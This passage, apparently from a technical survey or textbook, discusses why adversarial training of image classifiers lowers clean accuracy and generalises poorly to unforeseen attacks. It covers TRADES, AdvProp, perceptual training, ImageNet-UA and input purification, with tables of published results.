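Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unmodified inputs, because the model stops using non-robust features that help classify them. In the earlier three-feature example, clean accuracy fell by about two points. Image networks often lose far more, and researchers have proposed several explanations for the size of the loss.

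### Why some loss may be unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit on every possible classifier for their family of datasets, whatever the training method. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are:

- **x₁**, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- **x₂ to x_{d+1}**, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

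Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Each weak feature gives the right label 51% of the time, but their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that mean to −0.03, so the sign of the average is wrong 99.9% of the time, but the same shift can't change the sign of x₁.

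The theorem states that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

against this attacker. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using x₁ alone.

The limit comes from inputs in which x₁ points to one label, say +1, and the weak features point to the other. On clean data, the label of such an input is almost always −1, because the average of the weak features is rarely wrong. Under attack, the label is usually +1, because the attacker has reversed the weak features. A classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to treat them alike. Such conflicts make up about 5% of clean inputs and 95% of attacked ones, so each point of clean accuracy that a classifier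 gains by following the weak features lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points.

More data can't remove this limit, which applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. The limit depends on p being below 1, since a robust feature that identified the label perfectly would let a model be both accurate and robust. Human vision is some evidence that such features exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

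They also looked for the effect in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, which directly supports the explanation in a simple case.

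On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. The theory predicts this pattern because a larger budget makes more features non-robust, but other explanations predict it too.

### Too little data, small networks and wide margins

Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy because robust learning needs more examples. *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studied a setting where a model can be both accurate and robust given unlimited data, but needs many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. If a shortage of data were the main problem in practice, the loss in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows.

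Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the attacked images acted as extra training data. With more examples, ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy. This counts against the explanation that the accuracy loss comes from too little data, at least over the range they tested, but the loss could still start to shrink with datasets much larger than CIFAR-10.

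Limited capacity may also explain the loss of clean accuracy, since a robust model has to fit the whole neighbourhood of each image. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet-28-10 with the same ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 | Loss at 8/255 |
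|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 86.4 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 60.2 | 18.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 51.5 | 8.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 10.0 |

The larger network lost about two points less on the CIFAR datasets and one point more on Tiny-ImageNet. Capacity therefore seems to explain only a small part of the loss for networks of this size.

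A third explanation is that adversarial training requires margins that are too wide. The prediction must be the same everywhere within ε of an image, which is impossible without mistakes if images from two classes lie very close together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, where the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no mistakes on clean inputs but gets every input wrong under attack. One that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both cases, so it is more robust but less accurate on clean inputs.

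In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how images near the decision boundary affect adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, and counted an image as near the boundary if the model classified it correctly but an attack a tenth as large could change the prediction. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected robust accuracy and could raise clean accuracy, while weakening them on the other images badly damaged robustness.

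Correcting this brings only a small gain, however. Their full method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks near the boundary and adds a term that encourages consistent predictions between altered copies of an image. It improved clean accuracy by 0.8 points over standard adversarial training, while the total drop for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is around 11 points. Wide margins and limited capacity therefore do not explain most of the drop in these experiments. The main cause is most likely the loss of useful features, though nobody has measured its share directly.

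### The loss across 186 robust models

Papers on adversarial training often omit the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The last three columns show how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is, on average, than that of comparable ordinary models.

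| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The gap to the best ordinary model is larger because it includes differences unrelated to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model scores 99.5%, while an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common choice for robust training, scores 96.0%. The best models also tend to have more training data. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra data, but the best score stayed the same on every dataset. The best ImageNet score is from CoCa, which was trained on billions of additional images, so the filter clearly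 missed some models. Comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The gap to the best model is still relevant to someone who could deploy either that model or a robust one.

For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one (a proxy match). Excluding these models makes the loss in clean accuracy slightly larger on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 points smaller on CIFAR-100. However, only ten CIFAR-100 models remain, and they may differ from the excluded ones in ways other than the matching.

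The CIFAR-100 proxies also seem to contain an error. Bunzel lists the most robust model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That would put the proxy at 95.34%, which is exactly the figure the paper gives for the same network on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0 points from exact matches are therefore a safer estimate than the 17.5. Some of the paper's figure captions are also wrong. According to one, no robust model exceeds 64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the tables give a mean of 87.5%.

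These averages may overstate the loss from the best current methods because they combine old and new models, the newest from 2024. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. On two of the four leaderboards, one robust model beat its matched ordinary model by 0.4 points.

Unreliable features can also raise clean accuracy, so part of the measured loss may disappear on images from other sources. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), an ordinary vision transformer led its adversarially trained version by 11.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 7.4 points on copies with severe noise, blur and similar damage. On CIFAR-100, the lead fell from 22.0 points to 11.2. Some of the ordinary model's advantage may come from fragile patterns, although the gap can also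 narrow because both models do worse on damaged images.

### Adjusting the trade-off with TRADES

A model can fail under attack because it already gets the clean input wrong, or because it gets the input right but the attack can push it across the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues call the first rate the natural error and the second the boundary error. The two add up to the robust error. Their training method, TRADES, gives each its own term in the loss:

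min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term trains the model f on clean inputs with their correct labels. The second penalises the difference between the model's outputs on the clean input x and the attacked input x′. The attack searches for the x′ within the budget that changes the output most, whether or not the output on x was correct. The weight 1/λ sets how much stability under attack counts relative to clean accuracy.

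Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds about 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3.

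TRADES also did better than the standard method on a larger network. Ordinary training gave 95.3% clean accuracy, and the comparison model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy. TRADES reached 88.6% and 49.1% with a weight of 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% with a weight of 6. But Hou and Liu cite later work by Gowal and colleagues in which changing only the training budget gave plain adversarial training similar trade-offs. The new loss may matter less than having a setting to tune.

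### Extra data and mixed models

The second term in TRADES does not contain the label, so it can use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that first trains an ordinary model, then uses its predictions as targets for the unlabelled images. The robust model learns to match those predictions on both clean and attacked copies of the images, so it can benefit from the ordinary model's accuracy.

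In theory, whether extra data helps depends on why the loss arises. The RAAT paper analyses two classes that each follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, and proves that unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning. The number of examples required grows only with the square root of d. No amount of data would close the gap for the datasets of Tsipras and colleagues, because the limit is part of the distribution. VanillaBench does not show which case is closer to practice, because it does not separately report the losses of models that used extra data, which make up about a quarter of its ℓ∞ models on the CIFAR datasets.

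Another approach is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Yatong Bai and colleagues, does this without further training. Bunzel found that it had the highest clean accuracy of the 98 ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, at 95.2% compared with an average of 87.5%. This was 4.3 points below the best ordinary model.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines the parameters of two networks instead of their predictions. It trains one network on clean images and another of the same design on attacked images, and keeps a running average of their parameters. Late in training, both networks periodically restart from this average, which stops them from drifting too far apart. The final model is no larger than a normal one. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 65.5% clean accuracy, compared with 64.0% for standard adversarial training, and 35.9% accuracy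 under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0%.

### Methods from 2026

RAAT reduces the attacks that bring little benefit. Wang, Ding and Wang's method, SAFT, instead limits how many parameters change. It starts with a pretrained network, briefly runs adversarial training, and records which parameters have the largest gradients. It then trains only the top 5% and freezes the rest, because adversarial training seems to depend on relatively few parameters. In their vision transformer, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size.

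Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network (TCN) takes the attack budget as an input. A small extra network uses the budget to rescale and shift the main network's internal values, so one model can behave differently at different budgets. This adds 4.6% to the number of parameters. Training samples different budgets, and clean images appear more often than images attacked at any single budget.

The table compares each method with a baseline from the same paper, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Figures are percentages, with the baseline first.

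| Method and baseline | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, against TRADES | ResNet-18 | 87.9, 89.1 | 40.3, 46.1 |
| RAAT, against standard adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 82.9, 83.7 | 46.7, 47.9 |
| SAFT, against training all parameters | Vision transformer | 85.0, 82.6 | 41.2, 41.6 |
| SAFT with TRADES, against training all parameters with TRADES | Vision transformer | 86.2, 87.0 | 41.4, 41.0 |
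| TCN, against standard adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 84.1, 93.9 | 43.1, 45.2 |

Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, except in the last row, which uses 20 steps of PGD. The baselines also differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

SAFT mainly saves memory. It lowered clean accuracy in most settings and, according to its paper, does not eliminate the trade-off. TCN has by far the largest gain in clean accuracy, but its clean and robust scores come from different settings of the same network. It reaches 93.9% clean accuracy when the budget input is zero, and 45.2% accuracy under attack when the input is 8/255. Switching between settings is useful if the user can tell when an attack is likely; otherwise, the user still has to choose between accuracy and robustness. TCN's results are also weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where a WideResNet-28-10 version had 21.8% robust accuracy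 at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only for that budget.

### When attacked examples raise clean accuracy

Training on attacked images can improve clean accuracy if resisting attacks is not the goal. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) first confirmed the usual loss of accuracy. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image network, scored 81.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 78.2% after adversarial training. When they switched to clean images for the last part of adversarial training, accuracy recovered to 81.5%. With the same switch, the larger EfficientNet-B7 scored 0.3 points higher than it did after ordinary training.

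They suspected that the loss came from forcing one network to handle two different distributions of images. The problem would be most direct in batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance in the current batch. If a batch contains both clean and attacked images, the estimates fit neither group well. Their method, AdvProp, therefore gives each group its own normalisation layers:

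1. Attack a batch of clean images with PGD, using the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Pass the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the attacked ones through the auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the network. All other layers are shared.

The auxiliary layers are used only during training. The attacks were weak, with ℓ∞ budgets of one to four brightness levels.

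AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. Each result uses the attack strength that worked best for that network, and this selection may account for part of the smaller gains. EfficientNet-B7 improved more on harder images, gaining 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and 4.8 points on images with altered textures, where a network has to rely more on shape. The main drawback is the extra computation for the attacks, which *Fast AdvProp* (2022) was designed to reduce.

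This result is consistent with the limit described by Tsipras and colleagues, which applies to a model that has to resist attacks. AdvProp's finished network only has to classify clean images well, so it can still use non-robust features, while the attacked images encourage the shared layers to learn robust features as well. Mixing the two kinds of image is not enough to produce this benefit. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on half clean and half attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 92.2% from ordinary training.

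### Robust models used only for inspection

A researcher can train a robust network, use it to look for suspicious features in a dataset, correct the data and then deploy an ordinary model, so the robust network's lower accuracy doesn't affect users. Researchers can still find real problems with a less accurate network. Neuhaus and colleagues, for example, exposed the bird-feeder shortcut using a robust network with an ImageNet accuracy of only 57.4%.

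A large loss in clean accuracy suggests that the adversarially trained network and the ordinary one use different features, which is a reason to probe the ordinary network as well. Training with a smaller perturbation budget keeps the two networks more similar. In Hou and Liu's experiments, a WideResNet-28-10 trained at 1/255 lost only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and earlier work found interpretable gradients in networks trained against small perturbations.

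Researchers can also calculate the loss in clean accuracy separately for each class to decide where to start probing. A class that loses much more accuracy than the others may depend heavily on non-robust features. Some of those features may be core, so researchers still have to identify them before changing the data.

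## Why adversarial training generalises poorly to new attacks

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kind of attack used in training. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, each against one kind of attack. They then tested each network against four attacks: an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, a spatial attack that bends the image slightly by moving its pixels, and a recolouring attack that replaces each colour with a similar one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

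| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

A developer who tested the second network only with ℓ∞ attacks would report a robust accuracy of 49.0%, but the network's accuracy falls to 1.0% when an attacker can choose among all four types of attack.

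### The search covers only the chosen threat model

Adversarial training optimises a network only against changes within the chosen threat model. If an attacker moves a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change by 255 brightness levels. A search limited to 8 levels per pixel can't produce this shift, so training doesn't reward the network for resisting it.

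The two norms also allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 1. An ℓ2 attacker can change 16 values by a quarter of the brightness range each, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two sets of allowed changes overlap, which may be why each kind of training partly protects against the other attack.

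ℓ∞ training gave much of the protection against recolouring that training on recolouring itself gave (54.5%, against 65.0%). Recolouring replaces each colour with a similar one, which changes each pixel only slightly, so ℓ∞ training already covers many of the changes this attack can make. Training on recolouring does not give similar protection against ℓ∞ attacks, because recolouring must change all pixels of the same colour in the same way and cannot produce the fine patterns that an ℓ∞ attack uses.

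### A formal account of unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines unforeseen attacks by comparing the threat model used in training, called the source (S), with the one the attacker really has, called the target (T). An attack is foreseen if T lies inside S, in which case a low loss on S guarantees a low loss on T. It is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. Under this definition, an attacker who can choose between bending images and adding ℓ∞ noise is unforeseen for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, but one who can only bend images is not. Other researchers use the term more loosely, for any attack absent from training.

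If L_S and L_T are the expected losses under the two threat models and L̂_S is the loss on the attacked training images, then

L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

The first bracket comes from the mismatch between threat models and can stay large even with unlimited data. The second is the gap between performance on training data and on new data, which more images can shrink.

Dai and colleagues bound the first bracket with a quantity they call variation. Let h(x) be the list of features that a network computes from an image x. The variation of h over a threat model N is

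V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

V(h, T) is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two perturbed versions of the same image, averaged over images. The mismatch L_T − L_S is at most a constant times V(h, T). The constant depends on how steeply the loss and the final classifier respond to the features.

A developer cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so the argument depends on a link between variation on the source and variation on the target. For a single linear feature h(x) = w·x and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the variation is 2ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling the budget therefore doubles the variation, so a feature that varies little under the training attack varies only twice as much under the larger one. Dai and colleagues prove a similar link between different norms for a class of linear feature extractors. If the source contains only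 the unmodified image, every network has zero variation on the source, so no such link exists in general.

The evidence for real networks is experimental. Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 ResNet-18 checkpoints and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation in each pairing of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models. They did not plot this for spatial attacks, where a link is less obvious. They also concede that the bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under an unforeseen attack poorly.

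One remedy based on the theory is to add a penalty on source variation to the training loss. For a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.5% to 12.6% when the attacker could choose among several attacks, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The trade-off was better with ℓ2 training, where accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 11.8% and clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Some loss of clean accuracy is unsurprising, since a network that gives every image the same features has no variation but cannot tell classes apart.

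### ImageNet-UA

A test on four attacks may miss weaknesses that a fifth would expose. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA from six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. They are:

- **ℓ1**, which can concentrate its changes on a few pixels.
- **Elastic**, which warps the image.
- **JPEG**, which alters the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use.
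- **Fog** and **Snow**, which cover parts of the image with simulated weather.
- **Gabor**, which overlays a striped noise pattern.

The last four types of distortion (JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) were new. An attack optimises each of them against the network, so adversarial snow, for example, can be lighter than random snow and still reduce accuracy more.

Attacks of such different kinds have no common unit of size. Kang and colleagues therefore compare a model M with models trained specifically against the attack. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

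UAR(A) = 100 × Σ accuracy of M at εₖ / Σ best accuracy from training against A at εₖ

A score of 100 means the model does as well as one with specialised training would. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks. Using six sizes matters because an ℓ2-trained network resisted small elastic distortions quite well but failed on larger ones.

The researchers trained 48 networks against eight attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives some of the results. The budgets are for brightness values between 0 and 1.

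| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, about 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training gave some protection against attacks it had not covered. Past a certain point, though, a larger ℓ∞ budget made the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to the other six, so tuning the budget by ℓ∞ accuracy alone would produce a less robust network overall. ℓ2 training did better, although it helped little against fog. Training on both norms added 0.2 points and took twice the computation.

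Training without any attacks also gave some protection. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised the mUAR of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. These networks were first trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* presents a later, far more varied version of the benchmark, with eighteen new attacks, and reports several kinds of defence that narrow the gap.

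All these attacks are synthetic. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that resistance to synthetic damage is only weakly related to resistance to natural changes in the data, at least for networks trained from scratch. A good mUAR therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will work well on photographs from a new camera or a new hospital.

### Attacks that demand opposite features

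Training on every known attack is not always a remedy, because it can be impossible to resist two attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using the datasets of Tsipras and colleagues, which combine one strong feature with many weak ones.

In the earlier example, the strong feature was right 95% of the time, and an ℓ∞ attacker could reverse the 10,000 weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading that budget over the weak features moves their average of 0.03 by only 0.0002. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 0% under the ℓ1 attack. One that uses the average of the weak features has about 0.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 99.9% under the ℓ1 attack.

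No way of combining the strong and weak features resists both attacks. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1 and the weak ones now point to −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input labelled −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. The correct labels are opposite, so any answer that is right for one input is wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

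Results on photographs are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against an ℓ∞ attack (4/255) and an ℓ1 attack (about 7.8), either separately or together. The networks trained on a single attack reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, each tested on the attack it was trained on. If combining the attacks caused no loss of robustness, one network could therefore score up to 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging attack for each image. The best joint training method, which trains on the more damaging attack for each image, reached 61.1%. This is far above the 16.4% of the network trained only on ℓ∞, but only 8 points above the 53.1% of the network trained only on ℓ1.

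Training a network against two attacks separately does not make it as robust to a combination of them. A network trained on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each. On handwritten digits, allowing such mixtures lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Joint training on digits against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks also gave a misleading result. The network appeared robust to gradient-based attacks but scored only 52% once the researchers added attacks that use no gradients. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. A small change to a black pixel therefore had no effect, so the gradient there was zero and gave a gradient-based attack no information that a larger change would pass the threshold. This effect, called gradient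 masking, was caused by the training itself, which rewarded the network when the search for adversarial examples failed, even if such examples still existed.

### Perceptual distances

Another remedy is to replace the list of attacks with a single broad threat model, which allows any change that a person would hardly notice. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate this with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by the internal activations they cause in a neural network:

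d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of the network's activations for image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. The researchers showed people pairs of original and attacked images and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, an older image network, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Attacks that people found equally visible had very different sizes under ordinary norms, so an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget large enough to cover them all would be too large to train with.

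Perceptual adversarial training then runs as usual, except that the inner search stays within a limit on d. The table compares it with training on several attacks. All the networks are ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, and the four attacks are those in the first table. The last column covers LPA, Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, which searches within a perceptual limit. The last two rows are from Dai and colleagues.

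| Training | Clean | All four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several attacks, at random | 85.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average loss over several attacks | 86.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| Worst of several attacks | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, distance from the network itself | 82.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet, limit 1 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet, limit 0.5 | 86.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
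| The same, with the variation penalty | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 |

The network with the highest score against the four attacks, 27.8%, lost far more clean accuracy than the network trained on ℓ∞. At similar clean accuracy, perceptual training and training on the worst of several attacks scored about the same. Perceptual training is still more impressive, because it used none of the four attacks and took a quarter of the time. It protects against a broad range of attacks, but less strongly than specialised training. Under ℓ∞, the perceptually trained network with the limit of 1 scored 28.7%, while the network trained on ℓ∞ scored 49.0%.

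The last row offers the best balance, but the result may be sensitive to the size of the penalty. Halving the penalty reduced accuracy against all four attacks from 24.9% to 3.7%. Even with the larger penalty, an attacker who can choose among the four methods succeeds on about three images out of four.

It is also uncertain whether the perceptual distance deserves the credit. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept another part of the method, which penalises the size of a perturbation during the search instead of setting a hard limit. Their attack maximises

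L(x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂

with the same schedule of λ for every image. As with an adversarial lens, the size of the change can then vary between images, and it is larger for those the network classifies confidently. With the plain ℓ2 norm in place of LPIPS, average accuracy against unseen attacks was 5.9 points higher than that of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on ImageNet-100, at similar clean accuracy.

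They also object that LPIPS is biased. It measures distance using the inner layers of an image network, which respond mainly to the object. Changes to the background therefore add little to the measured distance, so the attack tends to alter the background. This is a drawback for a general defence, but it might help a researcher who suspects that the background is misleading.

### More data and larger models

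*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks used no gradients and included coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of about 13. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so these trends do not cleanly separate the effects of data and model size. Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, from the DINOv2 family, failed on 10.3% of attacks on average, slightly fewer than models trained on about 155 times as much data.

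The same researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images partly covered by masks. The networks generalised to masks of other shapes, but not to masks in new colours. Six people classified the masked images with more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, so the masks had not hidden the objects.

In a September 2026 review of the field, Hou and Liu consider the gains from approaches such as training on several attacks, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles to be limited. They also consider larger models and ensembles impractical because they need too much computation.

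### Purifying the input

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification. DiffPure, a method from 2022, adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild a plausible image. The diffusion model is trained only on clean images, so in principle the defence does not depend on which attack produced the perturbation.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts hidden patches of an image from the rest. Attacks disturb the relations between patches, so the model predicts the hidden ones badly. The method runs PGD in reverse, making small changes to the image that lower the prediction error, until the patches are consistent with each other again.

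Purifiers are hard to evaluate because their random steps and long chains of computation give an attack unreliable gradients. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists DiffPure at 71.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Dou and colleagues list it at 42.2% with the same budget and type of classifier, using 200 steps of PGD with gradients computed in full and averaged over 20 random runs. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the stronger attack probably accounts for most of the 29-point gap.

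Under the same demanding test, two purifiers from 2025 reached 47.7% and 55.8% accuracy. The best version of AMRM-Pure, which Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned with the classifier's loss, reached 62.1% under ℓ∞ attacks and 73.6% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1. Its clean accuracy was 93.1%. Each test used 512 images, so a difference of two or three points means little.

Dou and colleagues also report that their method outperforms adversarial training, 75.8% to 63.4%. Both figures come from AutoAttack, which they say overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers. An adversarially trained classifier has no random steps to interfere with the attack, so it is fairer to compare its 63.4% with the purifier's 62.1% under the stronger attack. The purifier has no lead in that comparison.

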